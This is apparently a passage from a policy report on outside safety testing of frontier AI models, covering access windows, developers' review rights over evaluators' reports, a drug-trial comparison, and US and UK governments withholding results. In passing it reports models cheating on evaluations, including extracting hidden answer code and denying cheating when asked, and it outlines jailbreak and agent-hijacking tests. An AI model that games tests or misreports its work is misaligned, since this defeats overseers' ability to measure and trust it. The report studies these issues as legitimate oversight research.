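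These answers describe the best case, because the survey asked for the longest period and the deepest access that any outside evaluator had received. Many evaluators are private companies, including all three testers that Google DeepMind named in 2026. A government institute may have had less time with the same model, or none.

Charnock and colleagues reviewed published test reports and found shorter windows. Some outside evaluators get no access before release, and some get less than a week. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the UK institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice, which gives guidelines for complying with its AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no developer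 that had given evaluators more than 20. This seems to conflict with the survey answer of more than five weeks, though that company's testing may never have been made public.

They put the practical dividing line at about three weeks. With less time, evaluators can use existing benchmarks and standard attacks, but usually can't design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Most of the access windows in the surveys and test reports are shorter than three weeks.

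### Why uplift studies rarely fit

The AI Security Institute has described its testing as tiered, with worrying results at one level leading to slower, more careful work at the next.

| Tier | What it involves | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Tailored elicitation, new attack methods, some work by outside experts | One to two weeks |
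| 3 | Full expert testing, sometimes including human uplift studies | Several weeks |

Human uplift studies are in the slowest tier, which the institute reserves for significant jumps in ability or worrying results from the second tier. If an automated test in the first tier misses something, the human study that might have found it may never begin. Testers who went through all three tiers in order would probably finish a month or more after the model arrived. The institute called the tiers a work in progress.

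Short access windows leave little time for laboratory trials. Suppose a developer provides a model 15 working days before launch. The testers spend three days fixing faults in tool use and keep the last three for checking their results and reporting to the developer, which leaves nine days for testing. They want to run a trial with 50 people using the model and 50 without it, in which each person does five days of supervised laboratory work. With ten laboratory benches, just the group using the model would need 25 working days.

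Preparation can save some time. The AI Security Institute designs its tests and drafts the form of its reports before a model arrives. Testers could also run the control group, which works without the model, months earlier, but they would have to give up random assignment.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Inside the institute, only people on a named list may know about a given test, and staff use code names for both the developer and the exercise. These rules would be hard to keep while recruiting 50 members of the public to use the unreleased model for a week. Query caps might also be a problem, since all 50 participants would need the model during the same working hours.

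A shorter exercise would fit within a short access window. In an afternoon, for example, volunteers could write plans for a laboratory procedure and experts could grade them. But this would measure how much the AI helps with planning, not with the laboratory work.

Pre-release tests therefore mostly measure substitutes for uplift. The o1 report is typical. Its biology section consists of American results on a published benchmark, LAB-Bench, and its cyber sections record what the model did by itself. Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency also read transcripts of the American cyber tests and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. This is useful evidence about ability, but none of it measures how much better people did with o1 than without it.

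Quick tests can substitute for human studies if earlier human studies have shown what their scores mean. Suppose studies of older models found that novices began to benefit once a model scored above 60% on a certain benchmark. Testers could then run the benchmark on each new model in a day and watch for scores near 60%. The AI Security Institute uses human studies for roughly this purpose, to learn what level of ability should cause concern. The method fails if the relationship between scores and uplift changes. A new model might score the same as an older one but be much better at noticing a beginner's mistakes, and the benchmark would miss the added uplift. The institute considers it an open question how well quick tests predict the results of slow ones, and advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

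### Longer access and its risks

Some testing has not had a pre-release deadline. The UK institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the work was not tied to either. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the teams met about once a week. The testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests, and OpenAI switched off the system that would normally ban their accounts. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards across many requests), and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker.

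Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses.

The US center's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows even more clearly how extra time can change a finding. The center used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release in July 2025. It found two security flaws but at first believed that no attacker could exploit them, and would have reported them as harmless if the work had ended there. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent's instructions, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

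OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The company was describing its own program, but the two cases support its conclusion, at least for safeguards and product security. Neither case was a study of uplift. The deep access also gave testers advantages that no attacker has, such as immunity from bans, so some of their findings would be much harder to exploit in practice. A test with such access can therefore overstate the danger, whereas the usual problem with short windows is that tests understate it.

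Testing can also continue after release, as Google DeepMind said it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with interim findings before launch and the rest afterward. Testers then have the final version and no launch deadline, so they can run a full human uplift study. The study can't inform the decision to release that model, and attackers may already be using the model, but the developer of a closed model can still tighten its safeguards. The study also helps testers interpret benchmark scores for the next model, so it may be worth finishing even if the developer replaces the tested model before the results are ready.

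Developers have security reasons for keeping access narrow. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven ways outside access could go wrong, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that stay active after testing ends. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. One of its examples is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta distributed it to approved researchers.

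The risk depends heavily on the kind of access. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous. Sending queries and reading the answers is among the least dangerous overall, though a patient adversary could, for example, use a very large number of answers to train a copy of the model.

Google funded the research, which covers private evaluators rather than government bodies. Government bodies may have better security, but they are also more attractive targets for spies. The researchers acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, but their ratings suggest that security is a much stronger argument against allowing fine-tuning than against allowing a few more weeks of queries. Security is also some reason to limit the extra weeks, since the controls they recommend include expiry dates on accounts and, to guard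 against jailbreaks, a time limit on testers' access.

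## Can developers change a finding before it is published?

OpenAI can change a finding before it is published, at least when the tester is a private organization. Its contracts have required outside evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything based on an unreleased model. Some newer arrangements, from fall 2026, let a developer remove confidential material from a report but not block its publication. The two government institutes have not disclosed which kind of terms they accept, so the private contracts are the closest available guide.

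### Five powers behind one word

People call at least five different powers "review", and a contract can grant some without the others. The invented trial used earlier can illustrate what each does to a finding on uplift. In that trial, 10 of 50 volunteers succeeded at a laboratory task with the internet alone and 16 of 50 succeeded with the new model, so the draft reports an uplift of 12 percentage points.

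The mildest power developers have is to correct factual errors. A developer might point out that the testers used an outdated version of the model, or that a software fault cut off its longer answers. Most such corrections improve the result, but they can also bias it, because a company about to launch a model has more reason to look for mistakes that exaggerate the danger than for mistakes that understate it. If a draft contains two of each and the company reports only the exaggerations, the published number will be too low even though every correction was accurate.

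Removing trade secrets can change a finding, because the company may consider the test conditions behind a number to be trade secrets. Suppose the testers ran the trial with two versions of the model. 16 of 50 volunteers succeeded with a version that had no trained refusals, which gave the 12-point uplift. With the public version, 11 of 50 succeeded, an uplift of 2 points. If the company treats everything about the version without refusals as confidential, the testers can publish only the 2-point uplift, and the report leaves out how much the model helps someone who can get past the refusals.

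Removing dangerous details, such as the name of the organism, the laboratory step, or the prompts that worked best, usually doesn't change the reported result. Readers can still see, for example, that the model raised scores on a task by 12 points, but they can't judge how closely the task resembles making a weapon, and other scientists can't repeat the trial.

A developer may also have the right to delay publication until it has fixed a flaw. This makes sense when the flaw is a way around a filter, but uplift has no quick fix, so a promise to publish "once the problem is fixed" may have no end date. Even a three-month delay can mean that a warning about the current model appears after a newer model has replaced it.

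The power to approve or refuse publication includes all the other powers in practice, because a company that can refuse can demand any change as a condition of its consent. The company can also use this power without leaving a trace. It may never need to do so, because testers who know that a company must approve their text may leave out whatever they expect it to reject. Nobody has measured how often that happens in AI testing.

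### OpenAI's contracts with private testers

In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how outside evaluators could publish what they found. OpenAI answered that evaluators who tested the released model on their own were free to publish, but that results from testing before release were under a non-disclosure agreement or required prior approval. Its system cards included excerpts that OpenAI and the evaluators had agreed on or written together, "with OpenAI having the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Sometimes OpenAI wrote its own summary instead and showed it to the evaluator before release. OpenAI did not choose the survey option of committing in advance to reproduce an independent report without redactions.

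OpenAI's answer on publication covers all the outside testers it listed for its o3 model in the same questionnaire, including the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Companies were asked to explain any differences between evaluators. OpenAI distinguished between testing before and after release, but not between governments and private firms. Either the institutes had the same terms as the other testers or the company didn't think the difference worth mentioning.

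A few months later, OpenAI released excerpts from the contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One clause allows testers to use their results for research only if they submit the text for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't restrict it to those grounds.

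The contract's definitions matter even more for uplift. Confidential information includes the output of "non-public models" and any work that testers produced with them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the proposed date of publication. Testers can therefore publish more easily about a version once OpenAI has released it. But OpenAI doesn't release the helpful-only version, so results from it can stay confidential long after the launch. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will be obsolete by then.

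The contracts also make their own terms confidential, so a tester would have needed permission to warn readers about these restrictions unless OpenAI had already made them public.

Unlike the survey, OpenAI's post separates the company's work with the US center and the UK institute from third-party assessments, listing it among "other mechanisms" that operate alongside them. The contract excerpts also call the tester a "Supplier", an unusual term for a government department. This is some evidence that the institutes have different contracts, but it doesn't show whether their terms are looser or stricter.

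OpenAI publishes some of its own evidence on uplift only in its system cards, where it decides what appears. The system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 report an exercise in which OpenAI invited experts to try biological scenarios of their own on a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

### How OpenAI has used its approval

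The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that published a report on GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with the company on August 1. Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone.

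METR described the terms more fully in its November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions about risk, and it reported making no changes to those conclusions. However, METR said OpenAI could still have legally stopped it from publishing any conclusion that rested on confidential material, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026) has an almost identical note, so the arrangement lasted at least until June 2026.

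OpenAI approved that report for publication, although it contains findings the company might have preferred to leave out. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made METR's main measurement nearly useless. That measurement estimates how long a task, in hours of human work, the model can complete half the time. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

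So OpenAI has approved reports that contained some embarrassing material. This offers only limited comfort, for two reasons. First, METR's overall conclusion was reassuring, because it did not believe the model had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself. There is no public record of an evaluator asking OpenAI to approve a finding that a model had crossed such a threshold. Second, readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved. If OpenAI had blocked one, the evaluator's NDA would probably have prevented it from saying so.

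METR's reports also covered different risks. The one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max explicitly excluded misuse and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear capabilities. A company might review a report on bioweapons more strictly than one on software tasks, and it would have better reason to do so.

### What nobody outside knows about the institutes

The only information about review in the o1 report of December 2024 is that US AISI and UK AISI shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the model's release. This could mean a phone call about the main results, a draft sent for factual corrections, or a draft sent for approval. The report describes the early model's trouble with tools and output formats, which is slight evidence against heavy editing because a company might have preferred to leave that out.

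Beyond this, outsiders don't know which of the five powers any developer has over either institute's reports. They also don't know whether the American and British terms are alike, whether one company has negotiated more control than another, or whether an institute may tell readers that a developer has removed something. If it may not, a heavily cut report can look the same as an uncut one.

Developers can presumably correct errors in the institutes' drafts and remove confidential information, since the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed for private evaluators all allow some of both. It is much less certain that they can also block publication. A government institute has its own budget and website, and a company would take a political risk by silencing it. But the institute will also want access to the company's next model, and it cannot demand that access under a voluntary arrangement.

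### Newer terms without a general veto

Private evaluators have recently obtained better terms. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members employee-like access to its internal systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, reported that the company can't veto the conclusions. But it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

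The first results, published on November 5, show how much a company can remove without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the cuts targeted information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that cuts had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

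A companion report shows that disagreement can survive such a process. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Under terms like these, the invented trial might produce a report that the new model gives novices meaningful help, with a note that the company had removed most of the evidence. Readers would have to trust the testers, because they couldn't check the 12 points or compare them with another model's result. They would still know much more than if the report had never appeared.

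However, Anthropic gives METR more access and stronger publication rights than it gives its other evaluators. METR has so far used those rights to report on AI research. The evaluators with weaker rights include SecureBio, a biosecurity organization with a virology test that developers use to assess biological risk.

OpenAI took a similar step a month later. In September it had set out principles for outside assessors that included time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that would work inside the company.

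Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has given the clearest account of its terms for pre-publication review. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI receives the report in advance and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the published procedure, Transluce can appeal disputed cuts to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee, both of which are within the OpenAI organization.

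Transluce is also barred outright from publishing results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. Every model is internal-only before its release, and a company that found a model too dangerous to sell would presumably keep it internal. If testers of uplift worked under the same rule, they couldn't publish anything about the models that worried the developer most. Transluce doesn't say whether the ban also covers versions of a released model, such as one that doesn't refuse requests.

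Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, negotiated terms that let OpenAI ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

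| Arrangement | Can the developer cut confidential material? | Can it stop publication? | May the evaluator disclose the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts with private testers, 2025 | Yes | Yes, if the text depends on non-public information | The released clauses grant no such right, though METR did so |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | It can request cuts | Yes, for results on internal-only models | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |
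| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | It can request cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Only for unconfirmed information from employees, as far as is known | Yes |

Critics of the OpenAI program have focused on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had a very narrow scope and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Limited access also affects what is published, because assessors can't include a message in a draft if they never see it. The company then doesn't need to remove the message, so the evaluator has no redaction to disclose.

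The right to disclose cuts is the most useful of the new terms, and it places little burden on developers. METR was already using something like it in the spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Such a statement lets readers distinguish a report that lost a few technical details from one that lost its main evidence. Neither government institute is known to include one routinely.

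### What happened in drug trials

Nobody can yet measure how much review changes AI findings, because no outsider has a complete set of test results to compare with the published ones. Researchers have made that comparison for medicines, where companies also pay for studies of their own products and often control what the investigators publish.

In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), a research letter in JAMA, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They read the trials' protocols, or detailed plans, from the committees' archives, and the resulting articles. Forty of the protocols (91%) restricted the investigators' right to publish. In 22 (50%), the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles mentioned these restrictions.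 The researchers found similar restrictions in a sample of protocols from 2004.

A larger study ten years later, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues, PLoS Medicine, 2016), found much the same. It examined 647 protocols of randomized trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to review or disapprove manuscripts. The researchers also checked the articles from 268 published trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 (74%) didn't mention the agreement. In 25 cases, the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the protocols contained restrictions.

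Both studies count rights, which a company may never use. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) looked at results instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps files on the trials that companies register to support a new drug, including each trial's original analysis plan. Turner's team took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

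| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed favorable. According to the FDA's files, only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were favorable. The drugs did work better than a placebo, but the average effect in the journals was 32% larger than in the FDA's data.

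The 11 trials in the fourth column are the closest parallel to a narrowed finding. They had failed on the main outcome named in the plan, and each article highlighted a different, favorable outcome as if it had been the main one. The figures in such an article can all be correct. A system card would do the same thing if it reported a gain of 4 points over last year's model and left out the gain of 12 points over the internet alone.

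None of these studies documents a company using its contract to change a paper. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors and sponsors had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Together, the three studies show that restrictions were common, that readers rarely heard about them, and that in one well-documented field the published record looked far better than the full record.

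The comparison with AI testing holds best for the first two points. AI developers also make the product, control access to it before release and gain from a good result. Some of their contracts contain the same right of approval that Gøtzsche and colleagues found in Danish protocols. Readers of a system card, like readers of those articles, can't see the agreement behind the text.

The comparison with drug companies fails in other respects. A drug company hopes to show that its product has an effect, while an AI developer usually hopes to show that its model gives attackers no meaningful help. If AI findings go unpublished in a similar way, they would tend to be the ones that showed uplift. That tendency is probably weaker for cyberattacks, because developers can also market a model's skill at finding software flaws to customers who want to defend their systems. The government institutes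 are also not paid contractors, and an academic investigator who depends on a company for funding has a stronger reason to give in to it than a civil servant does.

There was also no security reason to hide a failed antidepressant trial, whereas a report on biological uplift may be withheld because it is dangerous to publish. For all these reasons, the 32% can't be used to estimate the bias in AI findings, which could be larger, smaller, or absent.

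The biggest difference is that Turner's team could use the FDA's files to count the missing drug trials, because companies had to register trials with the agency before anyone knew the results. AI testing has no public register of planned tests and no complete archive open to outsiders, so a similar bias could persist for years without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

### Why developers should still see a draft

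Abolishing review would make some findings worse. On November 12, 2025, while METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the version being tested and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft two days later. Its report uses results from after the warning, except where it clearly refers to an early version. Without the warning, METR might have published measurements of a broken model. Testers who have a model for only a short time are especially likely to make mistakes that its developer would notice immediately.

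Developers also need time to repair what testers find. If the UK institute discovers a way to make a chatbot answer questions about pathogens, publishing the method before the developer fixes the flaw would help attackers. The time needed depends on the flaw. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, but work on its biological safeguards took months. A fixed deadline gives the company time for repairs without letting it postpone a report indefinitely.

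A full account of an uplift trial could itself provide uplift, because it would identify the steps at which novices usually fail and the questions that got them past those steps. Someone has to remove these details before publication, but it is less obvious that the developer should do it. Government weapons specialists know more about which details are dangerous, and they have no product to sell.

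The strongest argument for review is that it makes access possible. METR thinks it valuable that companies can share technical details with evaluators without those details spreading further, and it considers a check for accidental leaks "very reasonable". If developers expected every detail to be published, they would stop sharing model versions without refusals, raw reasoning and descriptions of their filters, and testers would learn less even though they were free to publish.

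These arguments support corrections, cuts and a limited delay much more than they support a right to refuse publication. A company could answer that cuts are sometimes not enough, because a conclusion can itself reveal a secret. METR found it hard even to describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they covered, and any published finding on an unannounced model reveals that the model exists. But secrets of that kind are temporary. Once the model is on sale, its existence is no longer confidential, and the company has reason to remove only a few paragraphs rather than hold back the whole report.

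## When does the government itself withhold results?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told the US center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Every assessment the center is known to have published since then covers a Chinese model. The British government has never promised to publish every result, and its policy is not to list the models its institute has tested. Either government can therefore withhold a result even when the developer has provided the model and asked for no changes to the draft.

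### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns the government's own cyber defenses, but one section creates a new way of testing advanced models before release. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
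2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

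Developers may ignore the whole process, since the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order counts the third step's 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which may come much earlier than the public release that some accounts use as the reference point. If a company planned to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 15, the government could receive it on September 1, 75 days before the public. The order doesn't specify whether officials would keep their access after the first 30 days.

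Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The full period, about 21 working days, would give testers more time than most of them have had.

The order moved the lead on testing away from the Commerce Department, the US center's parent department. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are in charge of the benchmark and the framework for voluntary review. They must consult several bodies, including Commerce, acting through NIST. Commerce is not on the list of those the NSA director consults about which models are covered.

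The order does not provide for publishing results. Agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the government's access to a model is subject to "nondisclosure requirements". In effect, the government promises the developer discretion in exchange for access to the model. An official who wanted to publish a finding might have to overcome both the classification rules and that promise.

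The order also covers only cyber capabilities and does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. So the center never had a duty to publish, even before the order.

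### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's retelling, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

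The White House did not deny the report. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Nobody has released the instruction, and it may never have been written down, so outsiders don't know whether it covered every kind of report or what would end the pause.

Security was probably not the only motive. The Journal's sources described a contest over who should review the most powerful models, and some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. There is no sign that the leading developers asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before, although that does not mean it wanted more results published.

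On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked them to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". His office announced the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The letter cites the Journal as its source for the halt, so it is not independent confirmation.

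Senator Ted Budd's case for publishing is mainly about competition with China (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In his letter, he praises the center for publicly showing Chinese models' security flaws and how those models compare with American ones. Both evaluations he cites are of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or argue that the public needs to know how much American models help attackers.

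Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The relevant sentence is ambiguous and may mean only that the director decides which models are covered. Neither reading provides for sharing the assessments with the public.

### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of August 1. Two days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official had confirmed this without giving details of the tests, including how the government would report results. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

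A few details reached the press. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one on August 5, after a White House meeting with large technology companies, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

In early September, more than 25 organizations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) summarizes their argument that the largest developers had seen the rules, that smaller and open-source ones mostly had not, and that secrecy would entrench the companies already ahead. On September 10, CBS News reported that the framework was still unreleased.

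Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with certain exemptions. It then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the group narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the documents that identify the trusted partners.

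On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it could not release any part of the 30 records, 60 pages in all, that the government had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the reply, which Protect Democracy posted online. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

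The government cited three exemptions for the seven-page document, covering classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged or internal deliberations. The first appears to conflict with the August description of the framework as unclassified. Either officials classified some of it later, or that description was wrong or incomplete.

The seven-page framework is secret, and it could easily contain a rule on publication, such as a ban on naming covered models or a date after which a developer may discuss its result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a participating company that doesn't mention a government test has chosen not to or has agreed not to.

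### Who runs the US center

In April, before the order, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the center's director, but the White House removed Burns after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

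The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as the center's acting director. Raman also runs all of NIST, and an acting director is probably in a weak position to argue with the White House about publishing a report.

The center's reporting line also began to change in October, when The Information reported that three of its senior officials would transfer to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said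 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, White House involvement began around April, before both the order and the halt.

On November 8, the Associated Press (AP) added to this in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials said that the center's officials "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House". The headline goes further and describes staff as already reporting there. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the center.

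An informal line to the White House matters because it leaves few records. A department head's formal order to change a report may produce a memo that Congress or a court can later obtain, but a White House official's phone call telling a tester that a draft is unhelpful leaves much less of a record. Critics told the AP they feared that the center's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, according to the AP.

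No public evidence shows that the White House has rewritten a finding, but the reports describe one official, Cairncross, with influence at several points. Cairncross reportedly helped give the June instruction and was due to supervise senior staff from the center. Cairncross's office also refused to release the framework and, in September, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers examine new models before the British did.

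As of early December, the center still had no known permanent director, and nobody had reported since the AP's story that the June instruction had ended or that the framework had been released.

### What the center published after June

The center has continued to publish some research, so the AP's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" goes too far. In November, NIST released the center's draft guidance on conducting uplift studies. The center has also published assessments of three models since the instruction: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3, from its competitor Moonshot. It assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute.

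It is unclear how these reports fit with the instruction. The pause may have exempted foreign models or ended quietly, or officials may have approved each report separately.

The three models' developers had either released the weights or promised to, so the center needed no access agreement to assess them, just as it had needed none for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The assessments it has published since June are therefore a selected group that covers none of the American closed models it sees under its agreements.

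### Britain's selective policy

Britain has no known equivalent of the June instruction. The UK institute kept publishing through the summer, including a test of whether five frontier models cheat on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The institute has never aimed to publish everything. Its early policy was to publish selected results, which gave officials a lot of freedom. Under such a policy, a result stays private unless someone decides to release it, and nobody has to explain why a particular model is missing. Officials would have to give a reason for each omission if the rule were to publish every result unless it was dangerous.

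The government applies similar discretion to the names of the models. In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, refused to give Parliament a "running commentary" on whether companies had made their latest models available or whether the institute had tested them. Ministers can keep this secret only by refusing to answer in every case. If they said no whenever a company had not shared a model, a refusal to answer would imply that it had.

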